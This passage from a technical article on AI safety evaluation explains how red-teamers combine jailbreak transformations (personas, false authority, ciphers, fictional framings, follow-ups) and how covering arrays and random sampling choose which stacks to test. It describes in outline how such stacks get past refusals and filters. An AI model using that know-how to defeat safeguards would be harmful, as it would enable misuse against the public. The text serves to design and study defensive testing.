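# Sampling combinations of prompt transformations in AI safety tests

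## Stacked prompt transformations and the size of the test space

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. Many also add filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. People try to get past these safeguards by changing the prompt. They translate it, encode it, set it inside a story or claim an authority they lack. A prompt that gets through is called a jailbreak. Safety evaluators try the same changes first so that the developer can fix whatever fails. This is a form of red-teaming, in which testers search a system for weaknesses as an adversary would.

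A *transformation* is one operation that changes the form or framing of a prompt but keeps the underlying request the same. Two or more transformations applied to the same prompt make a *stack*. Attackers routinely use stacks. In the human jailbreaking challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), most interactions combined several techniques. Current evaluations check whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. For example, the safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) has a component for this. But a model that withstands every transformation alone may still fail when two are combined. The number of possible stacks grows so quickly that evaluators can't run them all and have to pick a sample.

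### What one test measures

The evaluator starts with a harmful request, applies a transformation or a stack, sends the result to the model and passes the answer to a *judge*, the person or model that decides whether the answer counts as a success for the attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put this into symbols. A transformation τ turns a request P into τ(P), the model L returns an answer, and the judge J returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average over n requests is the *attack success rate*:

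ASR = (1/n) · Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

The judge sees both the original request and the answer, because a harmful answer to a different question doesn't help the attacker. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) counts a success only when the output is unsafe and satisfies the intent of the original request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses three automated scorers, for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful content, and all three scores must clear a threshold.

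A judge's mistakes can distort the measured success rate. On 600 responses that people had labelled, FAR.AI's judge counted 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the real successes. If half of all requests actually succeeded, the measured rate with those errors would be about 39 percent.

The name "attack success rate" is also a little misleading. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the figure counts requests that got an answer, so it depends on how many tries each request received. On 160 requests from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the reported success rate against the older open model Llama 2 7B Chat was 31 percent with one untransformed try per request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave each request fifty tries, increased the randomness of the model's output, and got 83 percent without any jailbreak. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*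 avoids the ambiguity by labelling its figures as the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse.

A transformation is responsible for an answer only if the plain request would have failed. FAR.AI therefore sent each of its 360 harmful requests ten times without any transformation. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered fifteen. Because these baselines are so low, almost any success rate worth reporting is due to the transformations.

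### Four kinds of building block

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, which they call primitives, from published papers, code repositories and online forums, plus a few of their own. They sorted them by the role each one plays in a prompt:

- 23 *core strategies* carry the request. Each has a place for the harmful request and works as an attack on its own. Narrative framings and document-completion formats belong to this class.
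- 21 *augmentations* add context around the request without containing it, such as a persona, a false claim of authority or invented earlier turns of the conversation.
- 17 *re-encodings* change how the content is written, by a cipher, for example, or by turning text into an image.
- 6 *follow-ups* are fixed messages that go out after the model's first answer, for instance to ask for more detail.

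These roles determine how the blocks combine. A stack has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one re-encoding and an optional follow-up. FAR.AI calls this list of blocks a composite. A composite still leaves some details open. For example, a block that wraps the request in structured data could use any of several file formats. The test can run only a version with every detail filled in, which FAR.AI calls a variant.

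The taxonomy leaves out methods that adapt a prompt step by step in response to the target model's answers. Those methods can be stronger, but they require more resources per target. Leaving them out also makes it possible to count the possible combinations, since an adaptive attack has no fixed list of options to multiply.

Other catalogues sort attacks by mechanism. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a taxonomy of single-turn attacks with four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and implements representative attacks from each category. The taxonomy classifies each attack by its dominant mechanism. This suits a benchmark that reports results by mechanism, but it is less useful for studying stacked transformations, because an attack that combines two mechanisms is listed under only one of them.

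### Counting the stacks

The number of possible stacks depends first on whether order matters, which it does when one transformation operates on the output of another. Translating a sentence and then enciphering it gives a different prompt from enciphering it and then translating the result. Bugnot and colleagues built ordered stacks from a set of 12 transformations. With 12 choices for the first position and 11 for the second, there are 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs without repeats. In general, n transformations give n!/(n−k)! ordered stacks of length k, so 12 transformations give 1,320 triples and 11,880 stacks of four.

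Bugnot and colleagues were able to test every pair of transformations. With 520 harmful requests and three target models, this came to 205,920 combinations of pair, request and model. Testing every triple would have required more than two million combinations.

Order does not matter when each addition has its own fixed place in the prompt. For example, adding a persona to the opening instructions does not change the text of an invented exchange further down, or vice versa, so the tester only decides whether to include each one. With n such additions, there are 2ⁿ possible subsets. FAR.AI's 21 augmentations alone give 2²¹, or about 2.1 million.

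The other choices multiply this number. There are 23 core strategies and 18 options for re-encoding, namely one of the 17 or none.

| What the tester allows | Calculation | Number of stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs from 12 transformations | 12 × 11 | 132 |
| Ordered triples from 12 transformations | 12 × 11 × 10 | 1,320 |
| Any subset of 21 on/off additions | 2²¹ | 2,097,152 |
| One core strategy, any subset of 21 additions, at most one re-encoding | 23 × 2²¹ × 18 | 868,220,928 |
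| The same, with one of six follow-ups or none | 23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 | 6,077,546,496 |

Timm and colleagues put the number of valid variants at over 100 million and, elsewhere, at "hundreds of millions". These figures fit the fourth row and are well below the fifth. They do not list every rule they applied, so readers cannot calculate the exact total from the four class sizes, but the order of magnitude is clear enough. Running 868 million stacks on all 360 requests would take about 313 billion prompts for each model, or about ten years at a thousand prompts a second. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the whole study used several hundred thousand prompts.

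Counts from different papers are hard to compare because they use different units. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) gives over 8 trillion compositions with only two tactics each. A composition there includes the particular text of the request and of each tactic, so every new wording adds to the total. The paper's method also has to sample, and at each step its search algorithm considers only 500 compositions drawn at random.

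### Validity rules

A validity rule excludes combinations that the tester expects to be senseless or useless. FAR.AI's main rule allows at most one re-encoding per stack, because chains of re-encodings tend to produce prompts that the model cannot parse. This leaves 18 options (one of the 17 re-encodings, or none). If each re-encoding could be turned on or off independently, as the augmentations can, there would be 2¹⁷ = 131,072 options, and the test space would be about 7,000 times larger.

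However, such a rule depends on an assumption about the target that can become outdated. A more capable model may read a doubly encoded prompt that an earlier one could not. A tester who keeps the old rule will not discover this, because they never run the excluded stacks.

Bugnot and colleagues instead built all 132 pairs, compatible or not, and then checked each final prompt for *persistence*, meaning whether the effect of each transformation was still present. Their automated persistence checks were right about 92 percent of the time on 266 hand-labelled prompts. This method finds incompatible pairs by testing them rather than assuming incompatibility from a rule. It is the better method when the space is small enough to run in full, which is not possible with hundreds of millions of stacks.

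A blunter rule is to cap the length of a stack. If a tester allows at most two of the 21 augmentations, there are 1 + 21 + 210 = 232 subsets instead of 2.1 million, and the space in the fourth row of the table falls to 23 × 232 × 18 = 96,048 stacks. Even with this severe cap, 360 requests would produce about 35 million prompts per model before any follow-ups, which is far too many to run. The rules also set the total from which any later percentage is calculated, so a claim to have tested some share of "all combinations" means little until the reader knows which combinations the tester ruled out beforehand.

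### Three goals, three kinds of sample

An evaluator may want to find at least one failure, estimate how common failures are, or learn which transformations cause them. A sample that works well for one of these goals can be nearly useless for another.

Bias is an advantage when the goal is to find failures, because the tester can use expert knowledge to look where failures are likely. FAR.AI had one experienced red-teamer specify 500 stacks by hand and drew another 1,000 at random. Against the two weaker models, the expert's list produced roughly ten times as many *universal jailbreaks*, stacks that succeed on at least 75 percent of the requests in a harm domain. One reproducible failure is enough to show that the safeguards can fail, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teams often aim for this kind of "existence proof" rather than a measurement.

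A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low. For random samples, one can at least calculate how much evidence a result without failures provides. If a share p of trials would fail, then n independent random trials miss every failure with probability (1−p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 percent, it takes 299 trials to bring that probability below 5 percent, a figure also given in Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). At 0.1 percent, it takes about 3,000. Kaur measures evidence by how far a result should shift the odds between two hypotheses. A run of 520 prompts without a failure multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 0.1 percent rather than 0.05 percent by only 0.77, which is close to no evidence. These calculations do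 not apply to a hand-picked list, because its trials are not drawn at random.

To estimate how common failures are, testers need a defined population of stacks and a known chance of selecting each one. If they have both, the size of the space hardly affects the precision of the estimate. If 50 of 1,000 randomly drawn stacks fail, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3.8 to 6.5 percent, whether the space holds a million stacks or a billion.

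The meaning of a rate depends on which population of combinations it describes. FAR.AI's random pool spreads its draws evenly over the 23 core strategies and otherwise samples uniformly. A uniform draw over all subsets of 21 additions contains 10.5 additions on average. Only 1,562 of the 2.1 million subsets have three additions or fewer, so 1,000 uniform draws would include fewer than one of these on average. This kind of sample therefore almost never includes the combinations used by an attacker who stacks two or three tricks. A tester who cares about that attacker can draw the number of additions first and then choose which ones. The resulting rate will differ, possibly by a lot, because it describes a different population.

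To learn which transformations cause failures, the tester compares stacks with and without a given transformation. The comparison is fair only if the transformation varies independently of the rest of the stack. The expert's list doesn't meet this condition because the red-teamer consistently included the blocks with a good track record, and the tester cannot separate the effects of blocks that always appear together. Timm and colleagues therefore used the random pool to calculate "marginal lift", the success rate with a block minus the success rate without it.

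Uniform sampling suits this purpose because it puts many additions in each stack. In 1,000 tests, each addition is present in about 500 and absent from about 500, and each pair of additions appears together in about 250. But marginal lift averages over whatever else the stacks contain, so a transformation that works only when combined with one particular other transformation will show a diluted effect, or none distinguishable from noise.

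Random sampling covers blocks with many alternatives less thoroughly. There are 23 × 18 = 414 pairings of a core strategy with a re-encoding option, so 1,000 draws test each pairing fewer than three times on average. If the draws are spread evenly across strategies and every re-encoding option is equally likely, about 34 pairings will, by chance, never be tested.

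## Covering arrays: what they guarantee and how many tests they need

Even a thousand random draws can leave some pairs of transformations untested. A *covering array* is a list of tests that includes every pair at least once. Software engineers use covering arrays to test programs with many settings, because most software failures involve only one or two settings, according to *Combinatorial testing*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A safety evaluator can treat transformations as the settings.

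Kampel (2024), in *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing*, gives the standard definition. A covering array CA(N; t, k, v) is a table with N rows and k columns in which every cell holds one of v symbols. Each row is one test. Each column is a *factor* that the tester can vary, and the symbols are its *levels*, or available choices. For any t columns, each of the vᵗ possible combinations of levels appears in at least one row. The number t is the array's *strength*, and testing at strength 2 is called pairwise testing.

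A covering array guarantees only that each combination it is built to cover appears in at least one test. It doesn't predict how the model will respond. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, makes this point about earlier work that used covering arrays to choose which distortions to apply together to a model's inputs.

### Five tests instead of sixteen

Take four transformations that a tester can switch on or off: a persona (A), a fictional setting (B), a translation (C) and an encoding (D). There are 2⁴ = 16 possible prompts. Five of them cover every pair:

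| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

The table consists of one test with every transformation off and four tests that each turn on all but one transformation. For A and B, test 1 has both off, test 2 has A off and B on, test 3 has A on and B off, and tests 4 and 5 have both on. Every other pair also gets all four of its combinations, so the five tests cover all 24 combinations across the six pairs.

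Four tests can cover every pairwise combination of three on/off factors, but not of four. Each pair of factors has four combinations, so each combination would have to appear exactly once, and every factor would have to be on in two tests and off in the other two. There are only three ways to split four tests in half, so two of the four factors would share a split. Those two would always agree or always differ, which would leave two of their combinations untested.

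### How the number of tests grows

Any t factors with v levels each have vᵗ combinations of levels, and each test contains only one of them, so a covering array needs at least vᵗ tests. If the factors have different numbers of levels, it needs at least as many tests as the product of the t largest level counts.

For pairwise coverage of on/off factors, mathematicians know the exact minimum. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give it as the smallest n for which

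C(n−1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The construction generalises the table above. The first test has everything off. In the other n−1 tests, each factor is on exactly ⌈n/2⌉ times, and no two factors follow the same pattern.

| Tests | Most on/off factors covered pairwise |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 15 |
| 8 | 35 |
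| 9 | 56 |
| 10 | 126 |

FAR.AI's 21 augmentations have about 2.1 million subsets, but a covering array would need only eight tests. On average, each extra test roughly doubles the number of factors the array can cover, so the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of factors.

The same kind of growth holds for any fixed strength and number of levels. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) reports that the minimum for pairs approaches (v/2)·log₂ k as k grows, and that the leading constant is unknown for higher strengths. The formula for pairs is inaccurate for small problems. It gives about 6 tests for 67 on/off factors, which need 10. For three factors with 12 levels each, it gives between 9 and 10 tests, but the lower bound is 12² = 144.

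The exact minimum size is rarely known outside the on/off pairwise case, and the general problem was still open in January 2026, according to *A Remark on Downlink Massive Random Access* (2026), which applies covering arrays to wireless communication. In practice, testers use arrays that are small but not necessarily the smallest. For example, NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* covers every three-way combination of settings for 10 on/off factors in 13 tests, while testing all combinations would take 1,024. The survey by Lawrence and colleagues shows that the minimum for three-way coverage is 12.

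Extra factors are cheap, but extra levels and higher strength are not. One of NIST's examples is a phone with nine settings, which have between three and five levels each and 172,800 configurations in all:

| Strength | Lower bound | Tests in NIST's array | Share of all configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 29 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 100 | 137 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 400 | 625 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 2,532 | 1.5% |
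| 6 | 6,400 | 9,168 | 5.3% |

Each step up in strength multiplies the number of tests by about four. By contrast, a panel of 34 on/off switches has 17 billion possible settings, but 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 cover every combination for any four.

### What random tests cover

Suppose the tester instead picks every level at random, with equal probabilities. One test contains a particular combination of t levels with probability 1/vᵗ, so N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ. The expected share of combinations that N random tests cover is therefore

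1 − (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ

The number of factors does not appear in this formula. It matters only when the tester wants no missing combinations, because more factors mean more combinations that could be missing. The last column below gives the number of random tests at which the expected number of missing combinations falls below one.

| Factors and strength | Tests in a covering array | Coverage by as many random tests | Random tests until less than one gap is expected |
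|---|---|---|---|
| 67 on/off factors, pairs | 10 | 94% | 32 |
| 10 factors with 4 levels, triples | 151 | 91% | 569 |
| 3 factors with 12 levels, pairs | 144 | 63% | 871 |

NIST gives the covering array in the middle row and says that random testing would need over 900 tests for full coverage. That figure is higher than 569 because a random set of 569 tests has one gap on average, so it will often have at least one. At 900 tests, the chance of any gap is about half a percent.

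The covering array's advantage is largest in the bottom row, where it contains every combination exactly once. Random tests often repeat combinations, so when an array reaches the lower bound of vᵗ tests and vᵗ is large, the same number of random tests will cover about 63 percent of the combinations.

If a few gaps are acceptable, the number of tests doesn't have to grow with the number of factors. Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues (2016) prove in *Partial Covering Arrays* that, for factors with v values each, vᵗ·ln(vᵗ/ε) tests are enough to cover every combination of values in all but a share ε of the possible sets of t factors. With on/off factors, strength t = 3 and ε = 1 percent, this comes to 54 tests, whether there are 67 factors or 67 million.

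A tester can also combine the two methods. Sarkar and Colbourn describe a construction that starts with random tests and then adds one test for each combination still missing. In their example, with 54 three-level factors at strength 6, about 12,400 random tests plus the additions total 13,162, fewer than the 17,197 in the best array known at the time. The random tests are still a random sample, so a safety evaluator can also use them to estimate how common failures are. Adding a few dozen tests to FAR.AI's 1,000 random draws would cover the missing combinations of core strategies and re-encodings.

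### Building an array

Greedy methods add one test at a time, each chosen to cover as many new combinations as possible. In the four-factor example, the first test has everything off and covers 6 of the 24 combinations. A second test with B, C and D on covers six more, and a third with A, C and D on covers another five, leaving seven uncovered.

The greedy method's fourth test switches on only A and B, which covers five of the seven remaining combinations. The two left over are "C on, D off" and "C off, D on". No single test can contain both, so the greedy method ends with six tests. The fourth test in the five-test array covers only four of the seven, but the last three then fit into one test.

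Greedy arrays still can't become very large. A random test covers, on average, a share 1/vᵗ of the combinations still missing, so at least one possible test must cover that share or more. If the tester always finds such a test, the number missing shrinks by at least that share each time, which is where the logarithm comes from. But finding the best next test is computationally hard, so practical tools use shortcuts. AETG, an early example, builds each test with a partly random heuristic.

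*IPOG*, by Lei, Kacker and colleagues, describes an alternative algorithm that adds one factor at a time, which NIST's software now uses. It starts by listing every combination of levels for the first t factors. For each further factor, *horizontal growth* gives every existing test the level of the new factor that covers the most missing combinations. *Vertical growth* then adds new tests for any combinations still missing.

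A small example from NIST's *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* has two factors with two levels and one with three. In terms of prompts, these could be a persona, a fictional setting and a choice of three languages:

| Test | Persona | Fictional setting | Language | Where the test comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | 1 | start, then horizontal growth |
| 2 | off | on | 2 | start, then horizontal growth |
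| 3 | on | off | 3 | start, then horizontal growth |
| 4 | on | on | 1 | start, then horizontal growth |
| 5 | on | off | 2 | vertical growth |
| 6 | off | on | 3 | vertical growth |

The four starting tests cover every combination of persona and fictional setting. Language adds 12 combinations, six with each of the other factors, and horizontal growth covers eight of them. One of the four missing combinations is "persona on, language 2". The algorithm adds a fifth test with those two levels and leaves the fictional setting blank. It then fills the blank with "off", because "fictional setting off, language 2" is missing too. The sixth test covers the last two combinations in the same way. Six is also the lower bound, because persona and language have 2 × 3 = 6 combinations and each test covers only one of them.

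IPOG does not always produce the smallest possible array. In the worked example by Lei and colleagues, which covers all three-way combinations of values for three on/off factors and one three-level factor, it produces 14 tests where 12 would be enough. Other programs, such as CASA, start from a complete table and improve it by simulated annealing, which makes small random changes and sometimes accepts a worse table to avoid getting stuck. These searches can find smaller arrays but usually take longer. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists CASA alongside AETG, Microsoft's PICT and NIST's ACTS.

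Adding one factor at a time is convenient when a new transformation appears after testing has begun. If the tester sets the new transformation to "off" in every existing test, the results remain usable because the prompts haven't changed. The tester then needs to run only the new tests, although there may be more of them than if horizontal growth had chosen the new factor's levels freely.

### Mixed levels and forbidden combinations

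In practice, transformations rarely all have the same number of options, and some options cannot be used together. The simplest way to handle mutually exclusive options is to make them levels of a single factor. FAR.AI allows at most one re-encoding per stack, so its 17 re-encodings become one factor with 18 levels, including "none". NIST did the same in the phone example, where nine factors represent 35 options.

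Other exclusions need explicit rules. NIST gives the example of an application that must run on three operating systems and three databases, with two choices each for browser, network protocol and processor. Ten of the 72 possible configurations are enough to test every pair of choices. But two of those ten can't be run, because one puts Internet Explorer on OS X and the other puts it on Linux, and it runs on neither. Deleting them would also remove the only test of Linux with the newer network protocol.

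Giving the generator the rule before it builds the array works better. The generator then removes the impossible combinations from the list it has to cover and proposes only valid tests. In NIST's example this gives nine tests, which equals the lower bound of 3 × 3. Rules don't always make an array smaller, since they also restrict which combinations can share a test.

Rules can exclude only the conflicts the tester knows about. If one transformation unexpectedly erases another, the array still lists the pair as covered, even though the final prompt doesn't contain both. So the tester also needs the persistence check described earlier.

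### Noise, causes and orthogonal arrays

Covering arrays come from a field that usually assumes the same input always gives the same output, an assumption Kampel states explicitly. Language models often violate this assumption because they choose words partly at random. A single failed attempt with a stack is therefore weak evidence that the stack doesn't work.

One answer is an array that contains every combination several times. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) gives an example with strength 6 and seven levels per factor, where covering every combination ten times takes far less than twice as many tests as covering each once. Such a small increase depends on having many factors, because large arrays already repeat most combinations. With three factors of 12 levels each, covering every pair of levels ten times takes at least 10 × 144 = 1,440 tests, ten times as many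 as covering each pair once.

It can also be hard to tell which combination made an attack succeed. Suppose the attack succeeds only in test 4 of the five-test array, where A, B and D are on and C is off. The tester can rule out "A and B on", because the attack failed in test 5, which also has both on. But "A on, C off", "B on, C off" and "C off, D on" appear only in test 4, so any of these pairs could be the cause. The cause could also be A, B and D acting together.

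For on/off factors, raising the strength to 3 lets an array identify a single responsible pair, according to a theorem that Kampel cites. Every other pair then appears in at least one test without the responsible pair, and that test fails, which rules that pair out. Kampel gives an array that does this for 11 factors in 12 tests. The method requires that exactly one pair is responsible and that it succeeds every time, and these conditions are demanding for tests of a language model.

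When outcomes are noisy, comparing averages is usually more useful, but it requires balanced tests. In the five-test array, B is on in two of the three tests with A on but in only one of the two tests with A off, so comparing tests with and without A would partly measure the effect of B. An *orthogonal array* avoids this by including every combination of t levels equally often. For four on/off factors at strength 2, this takes eight tests, and each pair of levels appears twice.

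Balance requires more tests as the number of factors grows. An orthogonal array for on/off factors needs more tests than it has factors, so 67 factors need at least 68 tests, and an array of that size exists. Simple pairwise coverage of the same 67 factors needs only 10. For many other numbers of factors and levels, no orthogonal array of a convenient size exists, which is one reason software testers moved to covering arrays in the 1990s.

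*Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (Yu, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) shows why balance matters before any data are collected. In the paper's linear model, if the design doesn't separate the effect of interest from an unwanted one, two different explanations can produce the same data, and no later analysis can tell them apart. Similarly, no analysis can separate the effects of building blocks that always appear together in an expert's list.

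Even an orthogonal array of strength 2 may not separate the effect of one transformation from the effect of stacking two others. The smallest such array for three on/off transformations, A, B and C, has four tests, one with all three off and one with each pair on. In these tests, A is on exactly when only one of B and C is on. An effect that B and C have only in combination would therefore look like an effect of A. Separating single effects from pair effects requires strength 3, and separating pair effects from each other requires strength 4.

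### Covering orderings

The arrays described so far determine which transformations a prompt contains, but not the order in which the tester applies them. In a *sequence covering array*, each test applies all the transformations in some order, and each possible order of any t transformations appears in at least one test, possibly with others in between.

Two tests are always enough to cover both orders of every pair of steps. One runs the steps in any order, and the other runs them in reverse. For 12 steps, NIST gives 16 tests to cover every order of any three steps and 86 to cover every order of any four.

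These small numbers are less useful for prompts than they look. Every test contains every step, so if there are 12 transformations, each prompt goes through all 12. Several others may have changed the text before the second of any two transformations acts. Sequence covering arrays make more sense for a short stack of transformations that the tester has already chosen. Four transformations have 24 possible orders, and six tests cover every ordering of any three of them.

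### On/off switches or slots

The choice of factors affects how many tests are needed, and how useful each one is, more than the choice of algorithm does. If a tester treats all 67 of FAR.AI's building blocks as on/off factors, they need ten tests, because nine can cover at most 56 factors and ten can cover 126. Those ten tests, drawn from about 1.5 × 10²⁰ possible prompts, contain all 8,844 pairwise combinations.

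But these prompts would be useless. In the standard construction, each transformation appears in five of the ten tests. One test has none, and the other nine have about 37 each. No model could be expected to understand such a prompt, and a failed attack would reveal almost nothing about the hundreds of pairs inside it. Many of the prompts would also contain several core strategies, although a stack should have only one. A different ten-test arrangement averages about 22 transformations in nine of its tests, but the tenth contains all 67.

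Limiting the length of the stacks fixes this but requires many more tests. The ten-test array was so small only because each test covered hundreds of pairs. There are 2,211 pairs of building blocks. If each prompt may contain only two blocks, each pair needs its own test. With three blocks per prompt, each test covers three pairs, so at least 737 tests are needed. A *Steiner triple system*, a set of triples in which every pair appears exactly once, achieves this minimum.

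Alternatively, the tester can model a stack as a fixed number of ordered slots. Each slot is a factor, and the transformations that can go into it are its levels. With three slots and the 12 transformations that Bugnot and colleagues used, there are 12³ = 1,728 possible stacks. Pairwise coverage needs at least 12² = 144 tests, and a *Latin square* gives exactly that number. A Latin square of this size is a 12 × 12 grid in which each of 12 symbols appears once in every row and once in every column. The row number gives the first transformation, the column number the second and the symbol in the cell the third. Any two of these determine the other, so every pair of choices appears exactly once. The 144 tests are therefore also an orthogonal array.

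The simplest Latin square numbers the transformations from 0 to 11 and fills each cell with the sum of its row and column numbers, subtracting 12 if necessary. Some of the resulting stacks use the same transformation twice. If the tester forbids repeats, deleting those stacks removes 34 tests and leaves 22 of the 132 valid combinations for each pair of slots untested. A better approach is to start with a Latin square in which each diagonal cell contains its own row number, so that all repeats are on the diagonal. Deleting those 12 cells leaves 132 tests, which cover every valid pair of choices among the 1,320 stacks without repeats.

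Pairwise coverage saves no tests when there are only two slots, because every pair of choices is a complete stack. The tester has to run all 144 stacks, or all 132 without repeats, as Bugnot and colleagues did. A three-slot array of the same size tests each pair of choices for two given slots with only one particular third transformation. If that third transformation makes the prompt unreadable, the tester may wrongly conclude that the pair doesn't work. Adding "nothing" as a thirteenth choice raises the minimum to 169 tests, but only 13 of them leave the third slot empty.

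The saving grows with longer stacks. Four slots with 12 choices each give 20,736 possible stacks, but 144 tests still cover every pair of choices from any two slots. This works because there are two 12×12 Latin squares that, when overlaid, contain every ordered pair of symbols exactly once.

| How the tester models a stack | Possible stacks | Tests for pairwise coverage | Transformations per test |
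|---|---|---|---|
| 67 on/off factors | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 10 | about 37 in nine tests, none in one |
| 67 building blocks, exactly three per stack | 47,905 | 737 | 3 |
| Two slots with 12 choices | 144 | 144 | 2 |
| Three slots with 12 choices | 1,728 | 144 | 3 |
| Four slots with 12 choices | 20,736 | 144 | 4 |

FAR.AI's own division into roles suggests a mixture of slots and switches. The core strategy is a factor with 23 levels, the re-encoding has 18 and the follow-up has seven, with "none" counted as a level for the re-encoding and the follow-up. The 21 augmentations are on/off factors. Together, these factors give the 6.1 billion stacks counted earlier. Pairwise coverage needs at least 23 × 18 = 414 tests, and 414 are enough if no other rules apply. To show this, suppose the tester runs each pairing of core strategy and re-encoding once, rotates through the follow-ups and switches each augmentation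 on at random with a probability of 30 percent. The expected number of missing pairs is then about 0.9, so at least one in ten sets of 414 tests generated this way covers every pair.

These tests contain about six augmentations on average, fewer than the 10 or 11 in a uniform random draw but still more than many attackers would use. A generator with a limit on augmentations could search for a set with fewer per test. Raising the strength to 3 would require many more tests, at least 23 × 18 × 7 = 2,898, because every combination of core strategy, re-encoding and follow-up would need its own test. In the three-slot model, strength 3 means running all 1,728 stacks.

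## When low-order coverage detects failures, and when it misses them

Raising an array's strength multiplies the number of tests, so a tester needs to estimate how many failures a pairwise array would miss. Researchers at NIST and elsewhere have counted how many conditions must combine to make ordinary software fail, and those counts are the main argument for covering arrays. But the counts come from programs that, unlike language models, mostly respond the same way to the same input.

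### How many factors trigger a software failure

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing each setting separately would have missed this failure. A pairwise array would include a test with both conditions if the tester had included a flow volume that low among the levels.

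Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* analysed 329 error reports from a scientific data system under development at NASA to find out how typical such failures are. It compared them with 15 years of US medical device recalls and with bug reports for the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server from Kuhn and Reilly's *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (2002). A later NIST handbook added network security software and part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, while the other failures had occurred naturally.

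The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of factors.

| System | Data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 194 bug reports | 28.6 | 76.1 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Web server | 171 bug reports | 41.7 | 70.3 | 89.3 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 329 error reports | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
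| Network security | Products in use | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | Planted errors | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Pairwise tests would have caught between 53 and 97 percent of these failures, and three-way tests between 74 and 99 percent. None of the failures needed more than six factors, and according to NIST, nobody had found one that did as of June 2025. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the "interaction rule". It recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance, but says this does not guarantee finding every defect.

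These figures may not generalise far, because the records contain only failures that somebody found. Kuhn and Reilly point out that bug reports don't show how thoroughly people had tested the software, so the easy bugs may have surfaced first, and the remaining failures could need more factors. The evidence on this is mixed. Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in medical devices already on the market were easier to trigger than those in software under development. But in the network security products, which were also in use, a single factor explained only 17 percent of failures.

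The counts could be too high or too low. Apache users often listed many settings when perhaps only one or two mattered, so some failures may have needed fewer factors than the table shows. Others may have needed more, because a Mozilla report might name one function as the trigger when that function set several conditions at once. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the factors.

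The share of bugs that pairwise tests find can also vary within one system. When NASA tested the planning software for its Deep Space 1 spacecraft, pairwise tests found over 80 percent of the bugs that affected whether the software produced a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the overall evidence "certainly not conclusive".

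### The assumption behind the guarantee

Suppose a failure has a *trigger*, a combination of levels of at most t factors. An array of strength t always includes that combination, so the tester will see the failure if the trigger always causes it, whatever else is in the test. In a safety evaluation, the failure is a harmful answer and the trigger might be a pair of transformations.

Kuhn and colleagues add two conditions. The software's behaviour must not depend on complex sequences of events, and each factor must have a small set of distinct values. When a factor has too many values to list, testers group them into classes and assume that all values in a class behave alike. A level such as "persona" is one of these classes, because it covers countless possible wordings. If some wordings work and others don't, a test of one wording is weak evidence about the rest.

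Language models also depart from the assumption because their answers are partly random, one transformation can block another, success depends on the request, and the order of transformations can matter.

### Random answers

If a pair of transformations succeeds with probability p each time it appears, n independent appearances will include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as with random samples. When p is 10 percent, a single appearance has a 90 percent chance of missing the pair, so a standard pairwise array could easily fail to detect it. Raising the probability of detection to 95 percent takes 29 appearances.

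| Success rate of the pair | Chance of detection in one appearance | Appearances needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 10% | 29 |
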